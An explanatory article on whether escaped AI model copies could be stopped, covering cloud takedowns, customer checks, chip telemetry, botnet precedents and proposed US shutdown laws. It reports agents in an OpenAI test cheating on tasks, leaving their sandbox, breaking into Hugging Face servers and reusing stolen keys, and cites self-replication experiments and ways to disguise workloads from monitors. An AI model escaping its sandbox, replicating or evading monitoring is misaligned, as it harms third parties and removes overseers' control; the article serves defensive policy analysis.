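# Could escaped AI copies be recalled? Cloud takedowns, customer checks, attestation and chip off-switches

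## What it takes to stop an escaped AI copy

An escaped AI copy is a running instance of an AI system on hardware that the system's developer does not control. A thief may have taken the system's files, an employee may have leaked them, or the system may have moved them itself during a task. Recall means stopping every such copy and keeping it from starting again. The word comes from consumer products, which are easier to recall. A carmaker, for example, has a list of the cars it sold, and the number of those cars does not grow.

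### Weights, inference and the harness

A trained AI model is a set of files containing numbers, called weights, which are produced by training and together determine how the model responds to any input. The files can be copied like any others, and the copy works exactly as well as the original, which stays where it was. Running the model to get output is called inference. A computer loads the weights into memory, takes in some text and calculates a continuation, one fragment at a time. Inference takes far less hardware than training, so whoever holds stolen weights can run the model without paying to train it.

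On its own, a model only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, turns it into an agent, a system that carries out tasks. The harness supplies the standing instructions, passes the model's output to other programs as commands, and feeds the results back to the model for the next round. In an interview with USA Today, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. He argued that the actor is replaceable, because if OpenAI cuts the connection, the harness can call a model from Anthropic, then one from Google, then a Chinese one. He concluded that, since a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a "kill switch" works.

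That conclusion seems too strong. A harness does nothing without a model to call, and every company on Nguyen's list can refuse the connection once it knows what is calling. But he is right about how much the harness matters. In its technical report on a July 2026 break-in by its own agents, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during a security test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran in ChatGPT's ordinary harness with the ordinary instructions. The company also traced the behaviour to training that had rewarded it, so part of the problem is in the weights and remains in any copy of them. A recall has to focus on the weights first because any competent programmer can write a new harness, while new weights require another training run.

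### What a copy needs to run

An escaped copy first needs memory. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 54 gigabytes before it processes any text. To answer at a useful speed, it needs all of that memory close to the processor, so it runs on accelerators, the chips built for AI computation. One common type, Nvidia's A100, has up to 80 gigabytes, and larger models need several accelerators wired together. The machine also needs electricity and an owner. The owner is either a company that rents out computers, in which case someone must open an account and pay, or someone who has agreed to host the copy or has not noticed it. A network connection is the least essential requirement. A copy can run without one, but it cannot then act on anything beyond its own machine or move to another.

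Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five "survival dependencies", or things an AI system needs to keep operating worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Over a few weeks, a single copy hardly needs factories or robots, but it does need the other three, and people can intervene in each of them.

In two experiments in 2026, AI agents secured these things for themselves on deliberately vulnerable machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes one by the American group Palisade Research, in which agents broke into computers and started working copies there. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes the other, in which researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere built a worm that did its reasoning on the machines it had captured. The security experts Live Science interviewed saw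 mostly familiar intrusion techniques, carried out on instruction, and thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would be easy to notice. Neither account reports a case outside the laboratory.

Min, in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports a headline success rate of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was installing another model rather than copying itself. Claude's weights are not public, so the researchers had it install Qwen, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Qwen models copied themselves, a larger version succeeded in 19% of attempts and a smaller one in 33%.

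The objection about conspicuous traffic holds better for large models than for small ones, which are easier to move but, for now, also weaker. One weight file in the Palisade study was about 119 gigabytes, while the smaller Qwen model ran on a single high-end graphics processor. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it needs.

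### Stopping a model at its source

While a model runs only on machines its developer controls, that one company can cut off its access to all of these things. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-documented example.

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution (no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898), and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face,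 which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran commands on 41 of its servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 in the attack.

The models were still running in OpenAI's own research environment. The agents had installed a small control script on Hugging Face's servers. It checked for new instructions every five seconds and sent back results, but it had nothing to do without a model to write those instructions. OpenAI could therefore end the activity from its own side.

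OpenAI was slow to stop the runs. The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping them at 17:37, five and a half hours later. By 20 July they had blocked any new run of the test. By 23 July OpenAI believed that it had shut down everything using the research model's family and locked away the weights, but another version turned up on 29 July. The attack on Hugging Face had ended long before the shutdown, so the shutdown did not stop it. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish.

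OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged them probing the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that cutting off a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy". He thought the harder question was whether a company would do it, given the liability and the customers who would lose service. But stopping the June run would not have cut off any customers. OpenAI says it let the run continue because the leaders of its incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant, although another internal team had seen some of this activity in late May.

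Ending a run also did not remove everything it had left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model came across key material that the earlier agents had stored and used it to regain administrator access to a server. During the clean-up, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

While members of Congress proposed bills requiring every developer to keep a working off-switch, OpenAI changed its own procedure. Automated monitors now examine the models' written reasoning and page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) requires the activity to be paused if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The company is also building tools to halt runs by type of agent or task, and a mechanism that ends a test when nobody answers the page. Its stated end goal is fully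 autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's inquiry did not cover the remedies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports less reassuring figures from Anthropic on its own monitoring. Of 40 purpose-built simulated attacks, half went unnoticed in all ten trials and only 8 raised the alarm every time.

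A month before the Hugging Face incident, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026 and applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) identified the Commerce Department as the source of the order, which rested on export controls. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for everybody that night because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

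The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic had disputed the grounds for the order throughout. It understood them to be a reported way around Fable's safeguards, which it considered minor, and it objected to "recalling" a product with hundreds of millions of users. The suspension took effect quickly. Some of the machines involved belonged to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds also offer Anthropic's models, but those companies work with Anthropic under contract. The suspension shut down a service and would have done nothing to a copy of the weights on a stranger's computer.

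### When the copy runs on other people's machines

If the research model's weights had left OpenAI in July, the copy would have kept running even if the company had stopped every run and locked away every file it owned. OpenAI would have had no logs from the new machine and no right to access it, and might not have known which country it was in. The worm that Clark describes was designed to run beyond any AI company's control. It used an open-weight model on captured hardware, so no company could notice the activity and revoke access.

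An escaped AI is harder to stop once it has made more copies, because shutting down one machine leaves the others running. In one Palisade test, a single instruction to the smaller Qwen model led to a chain of copies across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. OpenAI took about twice that long to go from an alert to its first attempt to stop a run on its own premises. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Palisade had planted the security flaws and real networks are harder to break into. But even if the copying took ten times as long, defenders would have to deal with machines in four countries, under four legal systems and possibly with four different owners.

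### Three results

"Stopping" an escaped AI system can mean several things, and a measure that achieves one of them may do little for the others.

The most modest result is finding a machine that runs a copy and stopping that copy. This ends whatever the copy was doing, which may matter a great deal if it was attacking a hospital, but the number of other copies remains unknown.

A larger achievement is to keep the total number of copies, or the computing power available to them, small, even though some copies survive. If each copy starts *b* new ones a week on average, and defenders stop a share *d* of the running copies in the same week, the total changes by a factor of 1 + *b* − *d*. If there are 100 copies, *b* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.5, the factor is 0.8, so 80 copies remain after a week and about 11 after ten weeks. If defenders stop copies at the same rate but also make new machines harder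 to get, so that *b* falls to 0.1, the factor drops to 0.6 and the expected number after ten weeks is below one. These figures are invented, and real rates would vary over time, but they show why keeping copies from getting new hardware can matter as much as stopping the ones already running.

Full recall means that no escaped copy is running and none can start again. The arithmetic above addresses only the first condition, because it counts only running copies. Weights on a disconnected drive use no accelerator and send no traffic, but someone can start a new copy by loading them onto a suitable machine. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which halts an incident by cutting off what the system depends on, from neutralising the threat, which has to happen before restrictions are relaxed. He warns that a contained system may leave dormant clones on scattered devices, and that lifting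 the restrictions too early would undo the containment. In his terms, keeping the number of running copies low is containment, and it has to continue for as long as the files exist.

Full recall is also hard to confirm, because it requires showing that no copies remain. OpenAI was searching its own machines, using its own records, for versions of its model, and still found one nine days after it had blocked the test. Anyone searching strangers' computers would start with far less access and far fewer records.

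Four measures could help stop an escaped AI copy. Cloud providers can find copies and take them down, voluntarily or under a legal order. Companies that rent out computing power can check who their customers are, an obstacle that the UK AI Security Institute has included in its tests of whether models can replicate. AI chips can give signed proof of what software they have loaded and roughly where they are. They can also require an operating licence, a signed permission that expires and without which the chip will not run at full capacity. These measures would still leave gaps for consumer hardware, which people own outright and keep at home, and for data centres whose operators ignore takedown requests or strip out the required chip features.

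## Finding and taking down copies at cloud providers

A cloud provider rents out the computers in its data centres to customers, who use them over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers, and some smaller firms rent out little besides accelerators. An escaped copy that pays for its computing power will probably rent it from one of these companies, which can cut the copy off without anyone's help once it has identified the customer. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system that has stayed inside data centres is relatively straightforward technically, but finding the hardware a rogue system is using could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

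In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued for using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. They gave providers four roles: protecting the models on their machines, recording who uses how much computing power, verifying what customers claim, and cutting off those who break the rules. They focused on the few companies that train the most advanced models, and their method begins by ignoring the vast majority of other workloads, which would normally include an escaped copy.

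### What a provider can see

A provider first learns about a customer from the account, which includes a name, a billing address, a payment card, and the network addresses from which the customer logs in. Customers can falsify much of this, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. The bill, which shows how many chips of which type the customer rented and for how long, is much harder to falsify because the provider set up those machines itself.

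Providers also track power draw, traffic between machines, and traffic in and out of the building to keep their data centres running well. Some also record how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, large and small providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such data already to tune their services.

Cloud providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data, so they can tell how hard a chip is working but not what it is working on. Heim and colleagues therefore rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, and cutting off a particular model as not currently possible unless the provider inspects the customer's code or data. They give the example of an AI system that behaves like a computer worm as a model a provider might want to cut off.

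Cloud providers receive abuse reports from outsiders. If a rented machine attacks a hospital, the hospital's security staff can see the network address behind the attack, look up which provider owns it, and write to that provider. Their report identifies one machine at one moment, so it is far more specific than a power reading. But abuse reports depend on a victim noticing something, so a copy that earned money by writing software for clients and paid its bills on time might never cause one.

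### Why training stands out and a running copy does not

A cloud provider can identify a customer training an advanced model from the bill alone, because training takes tens of thousands of accelerators running at a steady, high load for months. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the outside world. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of that size would use about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days.

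Training also has a recognisable rhythm, even on one chip. In each step, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), the software works out how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then it adjusts the weights (the update). Inference uses only forward passes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power draw drops briefly.

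Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, detected this rhythm with a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on AI models that were new to it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, needed no extra equipment because they used nine values that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They read these once a second on nine types of chip, and their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

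The second method is more practical for a cloud provider. Gargiulo and Kulp built their probe for inspectors who distrust the owner of the machines, since the owner could forge the chip's own readings. A provider checking a customer usually controls the software that collects those readings. The exception is a "bare metal" rental, where the customer runs all the software on the machine and the provider controls only the network around it.

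Both teams also tried disguising training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari still detected it 95% of the time on average when the disguise was new to their classifier and had been designed without studying it. Gargiulo and Kulp caught three of their four disguises at least 99% of the time. They caught the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time, but adding a rule to detect the power drop during the update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. These are good results, though the probe experiment used a single chip.

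These results are about training, however, and an escaped copy does not need to train. Even a perfect classifier would label its workload "inference", the same label it would give every company that runs a customer-service chatbot on rented chips. Power use across a whole building would not identify the copy either. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power supply to spare, because all the chips peak together, while inference left about 21%. That difference helps an operator plan a building, but it cannot distinguish one small inference customer from another.

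The smallest customers are even harder to observe because several may share one chip. The provider's software divides the chip into virtual ones, which hides the low-level readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to working out how much computing power each customer used and to detecting when someone has secretly repurposed a machine.

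Even a good detector could flag far more innocent customers than escaped copies. Rahman and Tajdari had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Suppose a detector for escaped copies had the same rate, and a provider used it to check 100,000 customers who each rented a few accelerators. If one customer was an escaped copy, the detector would flag about 3,060 innocent customers and, at best, the copy. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator about training runs, where there are far fewer customers to check.

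So a provider will probably need a lead from outside. The developer's network logs may show where the stolen files went, or a victim may have recorded an address. With a lead, the provider has to check only perhaps a dozen accounts, and the records it already keeps become much more useful.

### Customers who split a large job

Copies may also be spread over many accounts, each too small to attract attention. Bank customers do something similar, called structuring, when they split a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how providers could catch the same practice in AI training.

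They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model, and that these providers can record the key measurements without reading customers' data and can verify who their customers are. They also assume that providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator, which providers only partly do today. Finally, they assume that a developer wants the finished model within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more to train will be out of date.

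Their method first checks each job's total computation, speed of computation and traffic between machines against three limits, and marks the job as possible training if it exceeds any of them. The limit for total computation could be 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the executive order, so that the method still catches the pieces of a split job. The method then adds up a customer's marked jobs, both those that run one after another and those that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If their combined computation or speed is too high, an inspector reviews them.

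Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job cannot bring it back under the limits, because a disguise can add activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. They considered the possible ways of splitting a job and concluded that the method catches all of them except training in separate parts that exchange almost no data. They did not test this on real workloads. They also accept many false alarms, arguing that only a few companies can afford such training and that inspecting them costs little.

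Very little of this applies to escaped copies. By the estimate of 60,000 chips for 90 days, a customer would need about 600 H100s for the same period to reach 10²⁴ operations. A copy running on eight H100s would take more than eighteen years. Copies doing separate work also don't need to exchange data, so the one gap that Seferis and Fist concede for training would be the normal situation for a group of escaped copies. Eight chips are also far easier to obtain than 60,000, and well over ten providers offer them.

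The method would be somewhat useful if one customer ran hundreds or thousands of copies. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise large-scale inference. The customer would still look much like a successful AI company, but a real company of that size has staff the provider can phone to check.

### What encryption and US law put out of reach

A provider that suspects a machine is running an escaped copy may be unable to inspect what is on it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google limit their own access to customers' data. All three offer to encrypt stored files, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys, so that only the customer can read the data. All three also sell confidential computing, which uses the hardware to protect data from the machine's operator even while a program is working on it. Amazon says its staff can maintain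 such a machine only through a fixed set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

Customers have good reasons to want this protection. A hospital may not want Amazon's staff to be able to read patient records. But the same protection would hide an escaped copy's weights. The provider would still see the bill, power draw and traffic volume, and could still turn the machine off.

American law also imposes limits. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but ordinarily doesn't stop a private company from inspecting its own premises. Lu argues that a provider may count as an agent of the government if it monitors customers' data only because a regulation requires it to. Collecting usage figures is less likely to violate the amendment, because courts give less protection to information that people hand over to a business in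 the ordinary course of dealing with it. Customers who have encrypted their files have a stronger claim to privacy, and whether they gave it up by accepting the terms of service depends on how clearly those terms describe the monitoring. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment, since code can count as speech.

Lu was writing about rules for routine monitoring of customers, such as the US Commerce Department's January 2024 draft. A search after a specific complaint looks easier to defend, because a provider has its own reasons for wanting to know whether a customer is using its machines to attack people or store stolen files. However, the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally bars providers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions that include emergencies involving a danger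 of death or serious injury. A provider can still suspend an account without reading anything in it.

### The takedown, step by step

No settled procedure exists for taking down an escaped AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the question of how the world would shut one down as an open research question. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A provider would probably follow the ordinary computer security routine of detecting the problem, verifying it, containing it, removing it and recovering. Gruetzemacher also uses this routine as a starting point. The table applies it to a rented machine.

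| Step | Who decides | Cost of a false alarm | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer, a victim or the police write; the provider's abuse team decides whether to act | Staff time | No answer, or an answer after the copy has moved |
| Verification | The provider, using evidence from the developer | Strangers inspect an innocent customer's account | The provider clears the account and the attacks continue |
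| Account suspension | The provider under its terms of service, or a court | A legitimate business goes offline | A similar account opens within days |
| Isolation | The provider's security staff | Services that depend on the machine stop | The machine still exchanges traffic |
| Preserving evidence | The provider, sometimes on police instructions | The provider holds private data it did not need | Nobody can work out where the copy came from or went |
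| Deleting weights | The provider, once the developer and investigators agree | A customer's work disappears for good | The files turn up in a backup |
| Revoking credentials | Whoever issued each password or key | Staff and programs lose access until they get new ones | Someone logs in with an old key |
| Warning other providers | The provider and the developer, with their lawyers | A customer loses service at several companies at once | Another provider discovers the same copy by itself |

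A useful notice gives a network address and an exact time, because cloud providers reassign addresses from one customer to another. It also has to reach someone who understands it. During the Hugging Face incident, two well-staffed companies that were already in contact took days to realise they were dealing with the same event. In the software developer Simon Willison's timeline, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. OpenAI saw the connection only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

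Verification is probably the hardest step. The developer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of its weight files, and the provider can check whether any files on the suspect machine match it. A match is close to proof if the model is proprietary and the customer has no licence for it. But thousands of customers may legitimately hold the same file of an open-weight model, so a match doesn't show whether this copy has escaped. The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because any change to the file changes its hash. If encryption or a changed file defeats the comparison, the provider has to judge by the attacks the machine launched, the addresses it contacted, or text that resembles the escaped model's output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's text, might help identify and locate such systems.

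For a provider that is unsure whether to close an account, Heim and colleagues propose milder measures, such as slowing or limiting the workload while someone investigates. A mistake then does less harm, and a legitimate customer is likely to complain at once and explain what the machine is doing. But a slowed copy that is still connected has time to send its weights elsewhere, so these measures suit suspected fraud better than an attack in progress.

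The provider may also be reluctant to close the account of a customer who pays on time and has harmed no one, even if a developer in another country insists that the customer is an escaped AI system. Closing an account is easier to justify when the customer is sending spam or has stopped paying. Theft of a proprietary model gives the developer a legal complaint. Without one, much depends on the provider's terms of service or on an order from a public authority.

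Suspending the account prevents the customer from renting more machines or changing the existing ones. Isolating a machine cuts its network connection while it keeps running. A provider can do this even to a bare-metal rental, because it controls the network. It is better to leave the machine on at first, because shutting it down erases its working memory, which may hold the passwords the copy was using and its list of other machines. However, confidential computing can prevent the provider from copying that memory even while the machine is running.

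The evidence matters mainly because it can lead to other copies. For example, traffic records may show that the machine sent 100 gigabytes to another provider the night before. If investigators know of several accounts, they should isolate them all at the same time so that the remaining copies get no warning. The preserved evidence may include the model's weights, which someone could use to start another copy. Whoever holds it should therefore keep it on a disconnected drive and destroy it afterwards.

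Providers leave deletion until late in a takedown because they cannot undo it. Weights may also be in automatic backups and in storage the customer rented in another country. A provider can delete encrypted files even if it cannot read them.

Revoking credentials involves people outside the provider, because an agent that breaks into systems collects other organisations' passwords and digital keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's working systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the agents also used publicly exposed credentials belonging to other organisations. OpenAI could not cancel another company's keys, so each owner had to learn of the problem and then cancel its own. Revocation should therefore begin as soon as investigators find a key, without waiting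 for the weights to be deleted.

The same goes for warning other providers, which is the only step that reduces the number of places a copy can go next. The most useful information to share is file hashes, payment details and network addresses. Heim and colleagues note that sharing customer information raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law, since the providers are rivals. They suggest a secure system for sharing it that protects customers' privacy. If providers started setting one up during an emergency, it would be ready too late to help with the copy that prompted it.

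### What botnet takedowns achieved

Nobody has yet had to recall an escaped AI system across several providers, but police forces and technology companies have more than fifteen years of experience with botnets. These are networks of computers that criminals or spies have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The infected machines contact a control server for orders, and most takedowns have mainly targeted that server.

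Emotet was among the largest botnets. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over several hundred of its servers. The US Justice Department put the number of infected computers at more than 1.6 million over roughly the previous nine months. The police redirected these machines to their own servers and sent them an update that removed the malware on 25 April 2021. By November, Emotet's operators had rebuilt it with the help of another botnet, TrickBot, which installed Emotet on computers it had already infected.

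The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. It gained access to the botnet's control system, found more than 700,000 infected computers, and directed them to download a file that uninstalled the malware. The file did not remove other malicious programs that had arrived through Qakbot, and the FBI announced no arrests. Microsoft reported a new Qakbot campaign that December.

Lumma, a program that steals passwords, recovered even faster. Microsoft counted about 394,000 infected Windows computers in two months of spring 2025. In May it used a US court order to seize or block about 2,300 internet domains that the operators relied on, while the Justice Department seized the control panel that Lumma's customers used. This cut the operators off from infected machines but did not remove Lumma from them. The security company Trend Micro found that activity was roughly back to its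 usual level in June and July, so the operation outpaced new infections only briefly.

The PlugX operation, announced in January 2025, was smaller and more thorough. French police and the security company Sekoia had gained control of a server used to command one version of this spying tool, which had a built-in command for deleting itself. The FBI obtained court warrants and sent that command to about 4,258 computers in the United States. The warrants did not cover machines in other countries, where there were many more infections. This version also spread on USB sticks, and a command sent over the internet cannot remove it from a stick that is not plugged in.

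The Conficker worm shows how long copies can survive after a takedown. It appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers. Every day it generated a new list of domain names to check for instructions, and a coalition of companies and researchers blocked or registered those names before the operators could use them. The coalition largely succeeded, and the operators gave up. But in 2015, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected, six years after the coalition had cut them off. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had made no visible difference.

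Some lessons from botnet takedowns apply directly to escaped AI systems. Investigators had to act against many machines at once, under several legal systems, with private companies doing much of the work. Investigators reached large numbers of machines when they had a channel to all of them, but the botnets came back when people who could rebuild them remained free. An escaped AI system could likewise come back if a copy of its weight file survived.

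Escaped AI copies could be harder to disable than a botnet, because each copy makes decisions using its own weights, and even a million leftover copies could all keep working without a control server. Botnet malware mostly sits idle without one, like the script that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers. Conficker's million leftover infections were a nuisance, but nobody was directing them. With escaped AI copies, there may also be no central server to seize, and weights contain no command for deleting themselves.

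The hardware that large models need helps defenders. Botnet malware can run on almost any computer, including a neglected office PC whose owner never notices it, but a copy of a large model needs accelerators, which are far scarcer and mostly in data centres. The Conficker worm could survive for years because it cost its hosts almost nothing. But rented accelerators are billed by the hour, and the provider will look into the account when somebody stops paying.

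## Legal powers to order a shutdown

A cloud provider that doubts a developer's claim about an escaped copy may want a legal order before it closes a paying customer's account. Courts can already issue such orders in some cases. The operations against the Lumma and PlugX malware relied on court orders and warrants, and a judge can have the police seize a rented server used to commit a crime. But investigators need evidence of an offence, and if an AI system copied itself, it is unclear who committed one. A national court's order also has little force abroad.

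Since 2024, legislators in California, Washington and London have proposed AI-specific shutdown powers. All of these powers could stop a model on its developer's own machines, but they differ in whether they could also stop a copy on someone else's.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build in the ability to perform a "full shutdown". The final text defined this as stopping the training, the model, and any modified versions of it, but only where the developer controlled them. Earlier drafts were less clear about that limit, and supporters of open-weight models objected that no developer can switch off copies other people have downloaded. Wiener narrowed the definition in response.

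The shutdown duty therefore would not have covered stolen or escaped copies. Developers would have had to report stolen or escaped weights to the state's attorney general within 72 hours if the loss raised the risk of a catastrophe.

SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that operate computing clusters with a capacity equal to tens of thousands of H100 chips. These companies would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records of that customer, and be able to promptly shut down anything the customer was training or running. The shutdown duty would have applied to the owner of the hardware, no matter who made the model. But a copy running on eight rented chips would not have triggered it, because eight chips are far too few to train a covered model.

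Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His objection holds for escaped copies, because the smaller Qwen model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test would almost certainly have fallen below both limits. California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, requires developers to report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

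### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill applies only to companies that operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. The company must offer that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and together with its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

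A company that rents out a server does not meet these conditions just because a customer loads a stolen model onto it. The company does not offer that model to anyone and earns only the rent. Amazon and Microsoft might qualify because they sell access to other companies' advanced models, but the bill requires companies to be able to stop only their own covered systems. It does not require a host to look for, isolate or delete an escaped copy.

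The triggers for an emergency order fit an escape much better. They include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Another trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples of this include a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. An AI system that copied itself out of its developer's network would probably qualify, but the order would go to the developer, which would no longer control the copy.

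Theft by a person fits this trigger less well. A thief who runs a stolen model is arguably its operator, so a model that does what the thief wants may not be pursuing an unintended goal. The government might then have to wait for one of the other triggers.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending some accounts to shutting the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving officials direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then check compliance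 by audit or inspection.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Breaking the bill's general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue condition would owe a year's revenue from its model after 25 days. However, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This might excuse a company whose off-switch failed during an emergency.

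Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is slow for an escape, since Palisade's chain of copies took less than three hours. The Secretary could act before receiving the report, but often only the developer will know about the incident.

It is also doubtful that the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in, however, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so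 OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that the break-in was exempt.

Homeland Security might be able to interpret the bill as covering some action against escaped copies, because an order may require any proportionate action and the listed shutdown measures are only examples. The Secretary could perhaps order a developer to give cloud providers the hashes of its weight files, or to cancel credentials that the copy had taken. This would help with the notice and verification steps of a takedown, though the providers would still be free to ignore the developer. The bill also requires the Secretary to update the definition of a covered company every year. A future Secretary might try to add hosts to the definition, but a court could well find that Congress had not meant to leave such a large decision to the Secretary.

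The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill in September 2026. He said it would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The Turkish news site Anews reports that he wanted the companies, not the government, to decide when to use it. If so, the bill would require a switch but would not give the government the power to order its use.

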